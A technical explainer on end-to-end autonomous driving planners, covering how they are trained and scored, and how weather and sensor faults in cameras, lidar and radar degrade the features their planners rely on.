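# How End-to-End Driving Systems Behave When Their Sensors Degrade

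## What an end-to-end driving model is and how it is scored

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained model that takes in data from a car's sensors and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. The sensors are mostly cameras, sometimes joined by lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. The older design, still common in industry, is modular. One program detects objects and passes on a list of them, with details such as type, position, length and heading. A second program forecasts where those objects will go, and a third plans a path among them, often using hand-written "if-else" rules.

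The weakness of a modular system is that information can be lost between its parts. If a half-hidden cyclist scores just below the detector's threshold, the cyclist is left off the list of objects, and the planning program can't recover that near-detection because it never receives the images. An end-to-end model instead passes on learned features, which are arrays of numbers whose meaning comes from training. Training also adjusts all the parts together, so an error in the final path changes the perception part as well.

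The term "end-to-end" once meant a network that mapped a camera image straight to a steering angle, but its meaning has broadened. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that present-day models keep plenty of internal structure, including maps, objects and forecasts. It defines a model as end-to-end if training couples that structure to the final driving behaviour.

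### One frame from camera to waypoints

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, which is a convenient example because the paper and its supplement give the dimensions of nearly every part. UniAD's only sensors are six cameras, which together cover the full circle around the car.

An image network turns each picture into image features, still laid out from the camera's point of view. An encoder then converts these into bird's-eye-view features, a 200-by-200 grid seen from above with 256 numbers in each cell. No single number stands for "kerb" or "lorry", and only the later parts of the model can use the grid.

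Those later parts use the grid through queries. A query is a learned vector, here also 256 numbers long, that collects information through attention. The model compares the query with the contents of the grid, gives the best matches the most weight, and mixes the weighted contents into the query. UniAD starts with 900 queries for objects. Some detect road users that have just appeared, and others each track one road user from frame to frame until the model's confidence in it has stayed low for two seconds. Another 300 queries collect information about lanes, dividers and crossings. One query represents the car itself, called the ego vehicle.

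In the forecasting step that follows, the object queries exchange information with one another and with the map queries, and the model predicts six possible futures for each road user, six seconds ahead. The ego query joins this exchange, so it contains some information about what the other road users are likely to do. A separate part of the model forecasts which grid cells will be occupied.

The planner has the ego query attend to the bird's-eye-view grid once more, then decodes the query into six waypoints, half a second apart, covering three seconds. A last step adjusts the waypoints to minimize the sum of two penalties, one that grows with distance from the planner's original path and one that grows with closeness to cells forecast as occupied. A controller can then turn the waypoints into steering and braking.

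Hu and colleagues favor queries over boxes because, they argue, a query draws on a wider area of the scene, which softens errors made upstream. They show an example in which the tracking module misses objects and the planned path still looks reasonable. The example is hand-picked and proves little about how often this happens, but the idea is important when sensors degrade, because a planner that uses features can, in principle, act on evidence too weak to produce a detection.

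The model also receives two inputs that do not come from the cameras. The first is the navigation command, which is needed because the images don't show where the passenger wants to go. UniAD accepts three commands (turn left, turn right, keep forward), stores a learned vector for each, and combines the chosen one with the ego query just before planning. The second is ego status, meaning the car's own measured speed, acceleration and turning rate. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two places where ego status can enter: the bird's-eye-view stage, where the car's motion helps to line up grids from successive moments, and the planner itself. The released version of UniAD uses only the first. The choice matters because a planner that receives the car's speed directly can learn to rely on it and neglect the images.

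### What other planners read

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also builds a bird's-eye-view grid, but its planner does not use the grid directly. The model represents road users and map elements as vectors, with a moving car as a set of predicted tracks and a lane divider as a string of 20 points. The ego query attends first to the queries for other road users and then to those for map elements. The planner takes the result, along with the navigation command and, optionally, the ego status. VAD runs at 4.5 frames a second, compared with 1.8 for UniAD, because it leaves out the dense maps.

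*SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does not use a grid. Its planner takes in a limited set of objects and map lines, along with an ego feature that starts out as a summary of the front camera's image. The features for each object and map line come directly from the camera images. The planner proposes six paths for each navigation command, sets the score of any path that would hit a forecast road user to zero, and chooses the highest-scoring path that remains. To keep the car's measured speed from leaking into the planner, SparseDrive estimates the speed itself and carries the estimate over to the next frame.

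DiffusionDrive is one of a family of planners that generate a path by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Its planner reads the scene features along with noisy versions of typical paths, called anchors. Starting from anchors reduces the number of steps. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarizes this reduction as improving both the paths and the speed of generating them.

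### Models that work through language

A vision-language model (VLM) instead operates on tokens, which are small units of its input. It splits text into word fragments, while a vision encoder turns images into vectors and a bridging network converts those vectors to the same format as the text tokens. The language part of the model processes the image tokens together with a text prompt, such as an instruction to turn left at the next intersection, and often the car's speed and steering angle. It produces its output one token at a time.

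A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends this to driving. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as a = H(F(x)), where x is the combined input, F is the vision-language model and H is a head that turns F's internal state into an action, a. The head may be the ordinary text output, so the model can write its waypoints as digits. It may instead be a small network that outputs coordinates as numbers, or one that picks from a set of candidate paths or generates a path from noise. Some models produce a trajectory and a written rationale together. In others, the VLM reasons slowly and guides a separate, faster planner.

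Guan and colleagues remark that EMMA's practice of writing coordinates as text takes a lot of computation and is poorly suited to precise control. They also distinguish three easily confused uses of language: as extra teaching material during training, as part of the reasoning while the car drives, and as an explanation afterward. A model can explain its driving fluently and still plan a poor path.

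### Learning from human drivers

Nobody writes down what a good path is. The training data are recordings of people driving, and the model learns to reproduce the path the person took, a method called imitation learning. VAD's version of the training objective is typical:

imitation loss = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖Vₜ − V̂ₜ‖₁

Here Vₜ is the human driver's position at future step t, V̂ₜ is the model's waypoint for that step, T is the number of steps, and the bars stand for the absolute forward difference plus the absolute sideways difference. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the value of this formula over many thousands of recorded moments.

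Most models add further terms to the training loss. In VAD, two terms penalise errors in predicting the map and other road users. Three more penalise a planned path that comes within 3 metres lengthwise or 1.5 metres sideways of another road user, comes within a metre of the road boundary, or points away from the direction of the lane. These three penalties rely on the model's own predictions of road users and boundaries, and they apply only during training. When driving, VAD relies on what it learned in training and has no separate check on its path.

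Imitation has well-known weaknesses. The recorded path is only one driver's choice, and a different path may have been just as good. SparseDrive therefore compares all its candidate paths with the human one and trains only the closest one to match it. Drift is a harder problem. Good drivers seldom stray to the edge of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from there. A model that strays a little enters situations it has hardly trained on, where it is likely to stray further. Guan and colleagues still consider imitation the dominant method, though some recent models follow it with training on rewards for safety, progress and comfort.

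### L2 error and collision rate

Two numbers dominate the published comparisons. L2 error is the mean straight-line distance between the planned waypoints and the human driver's:

L2 error = (1/T) · Σₜ √[(x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)²]

with (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) the planned position at step t and (xₜ, yₜ) the human one, in metres. Collision rate is the share of planned paths that run into something:

collision rate = (number of planned paths that overlap a recorded road user or object) / (number of planned paths)

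Suppose a human driver goes straight ahead at 10 metres a second, so the car is 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. The model plans to be 10.3, 20.6 and 30.9 metres ahead at those times, and 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres to the left. The planned positions are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres from the real ones, and the L2 error is the average, 1.0 metre. If a car is parked alongside the third waypoint, one metre from the left side of the human-driven car, the planned path overlaps it and counts as a collision. If three paths in a test of 1,000 hit something, including this one, the collision rate is 0.3%. The L2 error would be the same if the model had planned to drift right by the same amount, onto empty road.

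Papers compute these figures differently, so comparisons are usually safe within one paper but often not across papers. In the example, the error "at three seconds" is 1.5 metres at the last waypoint but 1.0 metres when averaged over all waypoints up to that point. Hu, Yang and colleagues reported an average L2 error of 1.03 metres for UniAD, while Sun and colleagues got 0.73 metres when they scored the released model by VAD's convention. The collision rate, however, rose from 0.31% to 0.61%. Earlier scoring code had rounded obstacles to half-metre squares and assumed that the car never changes its heading. Sun and colleagues instead checked whether the outlines of the car and obstacle overlap.

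In the UniAD paper, Hu, Yang and colleagues used L2 error and collision rate to test whether the model's internal structure improves planning. A version trained to plan without any object, map or forecasting tasks had an L2 error of 1.13 metres and a collision rate of 0.77%. The full model reached 1.00 metre and 0.43%. A third version had all the tasks, but as separate outputs with nothing passed from one to the next, and it did worst, at 1.15 metres and 0.94%. The benefit therefore seems to come from passing the intermediate results to the planner, and it is proportionally much larger for collisions than for L2 error.

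### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Both numbers normally come from open-loop tests. The model receives a recorded moment and plans a path, and the scoring program compares that path with the one the human driver took. The plan never moves the car. However bad it is, the next images show the road from where the human drove, so drift cannot build up. The method's advantages are that it is cheap, repeatable and based on real sensor data.

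In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's plan, nearly always in a simulator, and the next images depend on where it ends up. The model can recover from its mistakes or compound them, and other road users may respond. Closed-loop scores therefore use measures such as how much of the route the car completed and how many infractions it committed. VAD's closed-loop results show why both measures are needed. On a set of long simulated routes, an earlier model, ST-P3, completed more of the distance than VAD (83% against 75%), but its driving score, which takes infractions into account, was 11 against VAD's 30. Closed-loop tests are limited in realism because, as Li and colleagues note, simulating both sensor data and the behaviour of other drivers remains an open problem.

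Three benchmarks recur in this literature. nuScenes is a collection of 1,000 real driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, with six cameras, lidar, radar and labels twice a second. Open-loop L2 errors and collision rates usually come from it. NAVSIM also uses real recordings but scores each plan for safety, progress and comfort in a simplified simulation, where other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the car does. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in which the model drives through a range of interactive traffic situations in the CARLA simulator.

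All three remain in use, and *UniTeD* (2026), which introduces a diffusion-based model, reports results on each. Guan and colleagues advise against combining such results into one ranking. A low L2 error on nuScenes shows that a model imitates a human driver well when it starts from positions the human reached. Models with high driving scores on Bench2Drive can handle the positions their own driving leads to, at least in CARLA's simulated traffic.

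## How weather and faults change what the sensors deliver

Fog, rain, snow and broken hardware affect cameras, lidar and radar differently because each works in a different way. A camera collects light already in the scene, while lidar and radar send out their own signals and time the echoes. Lidar uses infrared light with a wavelength of around a thousandth of a millimetre, and automotive radar uses radio waves with a wavelength of about four millimetres.

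### Cameras

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. Some of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, and daylight scattered by the fog arrives in its place. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, has one term for each effect:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at one pixel, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance to the object in metres. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through the fog. The extinction coefficient β determines how quickly t falls with distance, and is higher in thicker fog.

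*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), which presents a simulated driving dataset, defines visibility V as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its clear-air contrast. Contrast falls with distance d as exp(−βd), so setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives β = ln(20)/V, or roughly 3/V. At a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast.

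Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a dark car measures 20, the road beside it 120 and the fog 200. In clear air, the car and the road differ by 100. At 50 metres in this fog, the camera records about 160 for the car and 182 for the road, a difference of 22. At 10 metres in the same fog, the car would keep 74% of its contrast with the road. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second covers 45 metres in three seconds, so the last waypoint of its three-second plan lies where objects have lost about three-quarters of their contrast.

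Raindrops and snowflakes are larger and farther apart than fog droplets, so they appear as separate streaks and specks that hide parts of the scene. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which rain made images less clear and altered the edges, brightness and contrast of objects. Drops also stick to the lens. Snow can change how objects look. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions snow-covered cars, which look little like the cars in clear-weather training data.

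### Lidar

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back, so the exponent doubles:

P_received ∝ P_emitted · exp(−2αR)

P is the power of the pulse, R is the distance to the object, and α is the extinction coefficient at the lidar's wavelength. If α is about the same as β, an object 50 metres away in 100-metre visibility returns exp(−3), or 5%, of the echo it would return in clear air. Panwar and colleagues assume that the two coefficients are about the same, as do Mohamed and Huang (2026) in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. Mohamed and Huang's software uses a single coefficient to add fog to both camera images and lidar data.

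As long as the lidar can detect a weakened echo, it still measures the right distance and only the recorded intensity drops. Farther away, the echo becomes too faint to detect and the point disappears. In the thickest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulate, with a visibility of 50 metres, the lidar returns almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres. At that distance, the formula gives an echo 1.3% as strong as in clear air.

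Fog also creates false lidar points. Droplets near the car reflect a little light back, and because this light has crossed very little fog, it can be stronger than the echo from a real object. The lidar then reports a point in mid-air instead of the object. The simulators that both teams use keep the stronger of the two echoes for each pulse. The result is a cluster of false points near the car and an empty region farther out. A planner could brake for the false points or miss a real obstacle in the empty region.

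Rain and snow have similar but patchier effects. The rain simulation in *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) fills the lidar's field of view with randomly placed drops and traces each beam through them. When drops disturb a beam enough, the simulation either creates a false point at a drop that reflects enough light or deletes the original point. *WeatherGen* (2025), which generates lidar data for different kinds of weather, also simulates how a wet road reflects distant beams away from the car, so that the far part of the road disappears from the data.

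Rain rate alone is a poor predictor of what a lidar will record, because heavier rain does not always reduce the number of points. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which the number of points on a target fell as artificial rain increased, then partly recovered at the highest rate, 120 millimetres an hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. In another experiment, heavier rain weakened the echo but barely changed the number of points.

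### Radar

Fog droplets are only about 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres across, far smaller than the radar's four-millimetre wavelength, so the waves pass through almost unaffected. Panwar and colleagues consider the effect so small that they leave the radar data unchanged in their simulated fog. Rain affects radar more, because raindrops can be several millimetres across and scatter more of the signal. Xia and colleagues report that rain can weaken the radar signal and add clutter, though it generally affects radar less than cameras or lidar. In *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments*, Peng, Tang and colleagues (2025) also describe radar as robust in rain, snow and fog.

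4D radar, which measures distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and speed, captures less detail than lidar. One of the two radars that Wang and colleagues used has a resolution of 1.25° horizontally and 2° vertically, compared with 0.2° in both directions for their lidar. At 50 metres, these angles correspond to 1.1 metres horizontally and 1.7 metres vertically for the radar, and 17 centimetres in both directions for the lidar. A pedestrian standing beside a parked car could easily merge with it in the radar data.

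The review *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists other limitations. Radar returns are sparse, and signals that bounce off several surfaces can create false objects. Radar measures speed only toward or away from the sensor, so a pedestrian crossing directly in front of the car has almost no measured speed.

A signal that gets through bad weather may still be of limited use to a detector. Wang and colleagues trained the same type of car detector separately on clear-weather data from each sensor, then tested it on recordings made in real fog. It scored 37.6 out of 100 with lidar, and 9.0 and 2.7 with the two radars. The comparison is biased towards lidar, because the researchers based their labels on the lidar data and may have missed cars that the lidar did not record. But lidar also scored higher in snow, glare and tunnels.

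### Faults and other disturbances

Weather surrounds the car, and many of its effects grow with distance, whereas a fault can disable one sensor and leave the one next to it untouched. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of camera damage and five kinds of lidar damage. Some affect the whole frame, such as a shift in colour balance. Others are local, such as mud on part of a lens. A system that discards the entire camera image because of local damage also loses the part that is still good.

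| Cause | Change in the data | Sensors affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, snowfall | Low contrast, false or missing points | All cameras and lidars; radar less |
| Darkness | Weak signal and more noise | All cameras; lidar and radar supply their own signal |
| Glare | Washed-out areas | Cameras facing the light; sunlight can also add noise to lidar |
| Dirt, ice or water on the sensor | A blocked or blurred patch | Often one sensor |
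| Dead camera, lost frames | Missing or outdated images | Usually one camera; all if they share a failed part |
| Bit errors, heavy compression | Wrong colours, blocks, lost detail | One camera, or all on the same connection |
| Motion blur | Smeared edges | Potentially all cameras |
| Calibration drift | Objects in the wrong place | Often one sensor, but it disturbs the combination with others |
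| Errors in position and heading | Successive measurements that do not line up | All sensors at once |

Some faults leave the data looking normal. If a camera freezes and keeps sending its last frame, the image is sharp and well lit but out of date. If the car is travelling at 15 metres a second, then half a second into the freeze a parked vehicle straight ahead is 7.5 metres closer than it appears in the image.

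Calibration records where each sensor sits and which way it points. If a camera turns by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres to the side of its true position. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* that collecting the ONCE driving dataset required recalibration almost every day.

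Errors in position and heading affect more of the model's input, because the model uses the car's estimated motion to line up measurements from different moments. Even a single lidar sweep depends on this estimate. A car travelling at 20 metres a second moves one metre during each sweep of a lidar that turns 20 times a second. Software corrects the lidar points for this movement, but an error in the estimate distorts them.

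*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests motion blur in the images combined with random noise in the car's position and heading. The researchers calculate the car's motion by subtracting successive noisy positions, which magnifies the errors. If two positions half a second apart each have an independent error of half a metre along the road, the typical error in speed is 1.4 metres a second. Real positioning errors often drift slowly instead of jumping at every reading, which would disturb the speed estimate less but leave the position estimate wrong for longer.

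### How benchmarks imitate bad data

Researchers rarely have the same scene recorded in both good and bad conditions, so most alter clear recordings instead. Dong and colleagues altered the nuScenes validation set to create nuScenes-C, a benchmark that tests object detectors on 27 corruptions, each at five severities. Four corruptions imitate weather (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight), and ten imitate sensor problems such as noise, missing lidar points and interference between lidars. Another eight change the shape of objects or the lidar points on them.

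The remaining five corruptions concern motion and alignment. For example, Dong and colleagues imitate a bumped sensor by adding random noise to its calibration, and a delayed sensor by repeating its data from the previous moment. Some corruptions affect only one type of sensor, while others, including snow, change both the images and the lidar points.

DriveBench, which Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built to test vision-language models, covers only camera images. Its 15 corruptions fall into five groups:

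- **Weather and light:** brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain
- **External disturbances:** splashed water and an obstacle on the lens
- **Sensor failures:** a camera crash, lost frames and saturated colours
- **Blur:** motion blur and zoom blur
- **Transmission errors:** bit errors, reduced colours and video compression

nuScenes-C and DriveBench overlap less than their size suggests. nuScenes-C does not include darkness, lens dirt or a dead camera, and DriveBench does not include errors in calibration or position. A planner that does well on one may therefore have a weakness that only the other would reveal.

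Severity levels are also hard to compare. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) uses an image-filter library for camera fog, with a grey mask of up to 50%, and a physical simulation for lidar fog. Both have a "hard" setting, but the two settings may not represent the same fog. A flat grey mask also fades near and distant objects equally, whereas under Koschmieder's law distant objects fade more.

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) gives a visibility of about 500 metres for its lighter fog, with a coefficient of 0.3, and about 100 metres for its denser fog, with a coefficient of 0.7. These coefficients cannot be per metre, since 0.7 would then mean a visibility of about four metres. Even on another scale, the formula would require a fivefold increase in the coefficient for a fivefold drop in visibility, and 0.7 is less than two and a half times 0.3, so the stated distances are best taken as rough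 labels. The paper also applies each corruption to all cameras at once. This is reasonable for fog, but less so for the simulated sun glare, which makes every image 1.6 times as bright, because real glare mostly affects the cameras facing the sun.

### How close synthetic weather comes to the real thing

Many filters treat each frame separately, so they may draw new drops in every frame, whereas a real drop on the lens can stay in place for seconds. This matters for models that combine several frames, such as UniAD, because noise that changes between frames partly averages out, while a fixed drop keeps hiding the same part of the view. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies 12 camera corruptions at five severities to whole video clips, which makes such effects easier to study, although it starts from only 10 clean clips.

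Rain changes the road as well as the air. Wet asphalt reflects headlights and lengthens braking distances, and vehicles throw up spray that travels with them. An image filter that only adds rain streaks omits these effects. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) criticises simple overlays and introduces a dataset with puddles, glare and drops on the lens. The dataset's images are more varied than those overlays, but they do not reproduce the longer braking distance.

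People also behave differently in bad weather. Mohamed and Huang point out that fog usually means fewer vehicles and pedestrians on the streets, so real foggy images contain fewer objects. Drivers also slow down in fog, but when researchers add fog to a clear recording, they still score the model against the path the human drove in clear weather. Suppose the human drove at 15 metres a second and the model plans to drive at 10. After three seconds, the model's waypoint is 15 metres behind the human's, and this gap counts as L2 error even though slowing down was sensible.

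Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic weather differs from real bad weather, but report that detectors perform consistently on both. Later evidence is more mixed. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, 2025) tested models that label every pixel in an image, all trained on a standard set of street scenes. They compared each model's scores on 15 synthetic corruptions with its scores on real fog, rain, snow and night images.

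The correlation between the average synthetic score and the real score was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.87 for snow alone, even though synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a person. It was only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 for a brightness filter compared with real night images. A frost filter predicted scores in real fog better than the fog filter did, with a correlation of 0.68. Agnihotri and colleagues' results therefore provide some support for using synthetic corruptions to choose between models, but little for doing so in fog or darkness. The correlations also do not show whether a synthetic corruption lowers scores by as much as the real condition does.

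In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, a camera-based car detector trained on clear data scored 7.9 out of 100 in real fog, but between 22.7 and 30.6 in fog from three simulators. A fourth simulator gave 38.8, but that score was the same for every condition, so it probably left the images unchanged. Real fog seems to do much more damage, but the researchers added the simulated fog to different recordings, and the real foggy scenes may have been harder in other ways. Both radars also scored lowest in the real foggy recordings, even though fog barely affects radar, which supports this explanation.

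For lidar in light snow the order is reversed, with scores of 54.1 in real snow and 15.1 to 33.2 in simulated snow. The scenes used for simulation were probably harder from the start, since 33.2 recurs in several conditions and is probably the score on unaltered lidar data. The gap therefore does not show that the simulated snow is too severe.

Rain allows a more controlled comparison of real and computed data. For *REHEARSE-3D*, Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2025) recorded lidar data under outdoor sprinklers and added computed raindrops to dry recordings from the same site. They measured how well software could pick out the raindrops, using the F1 score, which combines the share of drops found with the share of detections that are correct. In heavy rain, a simple statistical filter scored 88% on the computed drops but only 32% on the sprinkler drops. A trained neural network scored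 almost 100% on the computed drops and 97% on the sprinkler drops. The computed drops are evidently too easy to tell apart from real objects, at least for simple methods.

Sprinklers also reproduce rain imperfectly. Raisuddin and colleagues set theirs to 10 millimetres an hour, but wind caused the measured rate to vary between 8 and 14 at different spots within 80 metres. They report that the average matched the setting, but Xia and colleagues cite measurements from the same test site in which a setting of 50 produced only about 31. Artificial raindrops can also differ from natural ones in size and speed. The scenes in this dataset contain no moving cars or people.

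Making synthetic weather look better may not be enough to improve a detector trained on it. In 440 comparisons, people preferred Mohamed and Huang's foggy images to those from an established method 93% of the time. Yet a detector trained on these images and then on real fog, with the default settings, did worse than one trained on real fog alone. Making the adjustments to the detector ten times larger during training on real fog turned this into a gain of up to 1.2 percentage points, probably because the detector could then overwrite more of what it had learned from the synthetic fog.

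## How corrupted features reach the planner

The planner works from learned features rather than the image itself, so noise or fog has to pass through the earlier parts of the model before it can change the path. Researchers have often corrupted the input and scored the resulting plan, but they have measured the stages in between less often, and some of the usual explanation is inference.

### From noisy pixels to a different path

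Strong Gaussian noise in a camera image adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel. The image network computes its features from weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, with weights suited to clean images. The noise shifts those sums, and some features take values that never occurred in training, so the later parts of the model have not learned how to use them. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, by Fang, Cui and colleagues, describes the features as drifting into regions where training data are sparse. The paper cites earlier work for this and does not measure the drift in driving models.

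Detection confidence changes next. For each object query, the model outputs a score q between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the object is there. Fang and colleagues argue that severe corruption flattens these scores, so that clear yes-or-no answers move towards the middle. They express the uncertainty as binary entropy:

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

If the parked car's score drops from 0.95 to 0.6, its entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 at a score of 0.5. But if the score drops to 0.05, the entropy is 0.20 again, and the model is now confident that the lane is empty. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that the detections are right, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They too support the flattening with citations, not their own measurements.

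The object and lane queries then use these features. SparseDrive starts from a guessed box, collects image features at points around it, and uses them to correct the box's position, size, heading and speed. It repeats this several times, so one bad correction makes the next round sample the wrong part of the image. It refines lane lines the same way, representing each line as a series of points. The model may place the parked car two metres to one side of its true position, or score it too low to count as an object.

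There is better evidence for this step. Detectors lose accuracy on corrupted images, and *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for detection, tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning in simulated snow, rain and fog, for both SparseDrive and the paper's own model, MomAD. Such scores can show several stages getting worse together, but not that a particular missed car caused a particular bad path.

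Fang and colleagues came closer to a causal test by leaving the noise in UniAD's images and using existing adaptation methods to adjust only the perception side of the model. The best results undid about 17% of the rise in collision rate and 9% of the rise in L2 error. At least part of the damage therefore passes through perception, but the recovery is too small to show how much.

### What memory carries forward

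Most of these models also keep features from earlier frames. If the parked car was clearly visible a second ago, these stored features can keep it in the model's representation of the scene while the current image is unreadable. But if the earlier frames were noisy too, the stored features carry over errors, such as an object in the wrong place or one that does not exist.

Planners depend heavily on features from earlier frames, even in good conditions. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of SparseDrive that links the current features of each object and the ego vehicle to their own past features, L2 error on clean data rose from 0.61 to 0.77 metres and the collision rate doubled from 0.08% to 0.16%.

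Errors in position and heading also spoil memory, because they misplace old features relative to new ones even when every image is perfectly sharp.

The scores that Fang and colleagues give for successive parts of a scene show only weak signs that plans get worse as a noisy scene goes on, as they should if memory steadily accumulated error. Under Gaussian noise, UniAD's L2 error rose from 1.29 metres in frames 6 to 10 to 1.43 metres in frames 31 to 35. Over the same period, SparseDrive's error fell from 1.55 to 1.43 metres, and DistillDrive's also fell slightly.

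All three models did worst in the first five frames, when they had the least history, which suggests that even a noisy memory may be better than none. However, driving situations also differ between frames, and the paper gives no scores for the same frames without noise. Gaussian noise is also a favourable case for memory, since it partly averages out over several frames.

*MomADv2* (2026) tries to keep reliable memory and suppress memory that is stale or conflicts with the navigation command. It reports steadier plans over six seconds on nuScenes and NAVSIM, which supports the general idea, but these results do not show whether the model can recognise memory corrupted by fog or a faulty camera.

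### What the planner attends to

The planner finally gathers what it needs through attention. In the standard form, each item i in the scene gets a matching score sᵢ, and the model turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the parked car has a score of 3, and a lane line and a patch of background each have a score of 1. The car gets 79% of the weight and the other two get about 11% each. If noise lowers the car's score to 1, each gets a third. The planner still receives a full mixture of features, but the mixture contains much less of the car, and nothing in the calculation flags the loss.

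A planner can attend to the wrong places even when its images are clean. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) plotted where a planner's attention fell on its bird's-eye-view grid in CARLA. In one scene, attention was scattered over random cells, with hardly any on the oncoming traffic. In another, the planner attended strongly to a traffic light and then ran the red light, so strong attention to an object doesn't guarantee a correct response. Because these images were uncorrupted, it is still an inference that corruption shifts attention towards whatever remains visible, though the arithmetic of attention makes it likely.

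### Why passing features both helps and hurts

The argument for passing features to the planner is that evidence too weak to produce a detection can still influence the path. SparseDrive gives its planner a summary of the front camera's image partly for this reason, since the summary carries some information about obstacles the detector can't recognise. When Sun and colleagues replaced this summary with random values and removed the car's own geometry, the collision rate on clean data rose from 0.08% to 0.11%. A rise is expected, but the nuScenes validation set has only about 6,000 frames, so the difference is roughly two plans.

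*End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) offers some support from a simpler task, following another car in varied weather. It compares a model whose perception and planning were trained together with one whose perception was trained first and then used as the input to a planner. The two-stage version passed more of its perception errors on to the planned path and made more abrupt manoeuvres. This result favours joint training, but it is weaker evidence about features as such, since both versions were neural networks rather than conventional systems with hand-written rules.

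A loss of information is hard to see in an end-to-end system. When a modular system hits a parked car, an engineer can check whether the car was on the object list. An end-to-end planner may have no such list. CoIRL-AD, a planner that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, has no trained detection output on its imitation side. UniAD and SparseDrive do output detected objects, but their planners also use features that never appear in that output, so the planned path can run through a parked car that is on the list.

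Features also don't automatically come with a measure of how reliable they are. *SUPER-AD* (2025) argues that earlier planners, including those that combine cameras with lidar, don't account for uncertainty in perception. Its planner takes that uncertainty as an extra input, so it can drive more cautiously around a region where perception is uncertain without having to ignore it.

Safety steps that rely on the model's own detections also can't account for objects the model misses. SparseDrive lowers the score of any path predicted to hit another road user, which reduced the collision rate on clean data from 0.12% to 0.08%. But if the model misses the parked car, this rule doesn't lower the score of a path through it.

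UniAD's last step, which moves the path away from cells that the model expects to be occupied, can increase collisions. When Sun and colleagues rescored UniAD with their stricter collision check, its collision rate was 0.25% without this step and 0.61% with it. Adding the step to SparseDrive raised the rate from 0.12% to 0.30%. Both tests used clean images, and corruption would make the occupancy forecasts even less reliable.

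### One path, a denoised path or several candidates

Planners also differ in how they handle uncertain features. UniAD regresses a single path, calculating its waypoints directly. When there are two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, that path can fall between them, which Holtz and colleagues describe as interpolating between the possible paths. Blurred or noisy features probably make this more common, because they make more paths seem plausible.

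A diffusion planner such as DiffusionDrive can plan a path to the left or right of a parked car without averaging the two. It learns to remove noise from waypoints, which does not teach it to remove noise from camera images. The planner uses the scene features as it denoises the waypoints, so if the car is missing from those features, it can produce a smooth, plausible path straight into the car.

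Diffusion had a modest advantage in a direct comparison on clean images. Holtz and colleagues gave a regression planner and a diffusion planner the same perception network and had both output timed waypoints. On Bench2Drive, the regression planner had a success rate of 52% and the diffusion planner 56%, with a standard deviation of nearly five points for the diffusion planner. The diffusion planner also had fewer failures caused by driving at the wrong speed.

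SparseDrive instead proposes several paths and picks one. Sun and colleagues found that, on clean data, increasing the number of proposed paths from one to six reduced the collision rate from 0.25% to 0.07% and L2 error from 0.69 to 0.61 metres. Nine paths were worse than six, at 0.15% and 0.66 metres.

*GGDriver* (2026) points out that planners usually summarize the scene once, before any path exists, and that every candidate path depends on this summary. Generating more candidates therefore adds no evidence. If the summary lacks the parked car, none of the six candidates accounts for it. GGDriver first forms rough paths and then collects further evidence for each, mostly from the area along the path. The model can then detect the car it missed, but only if the camera data still contain a trace of it.

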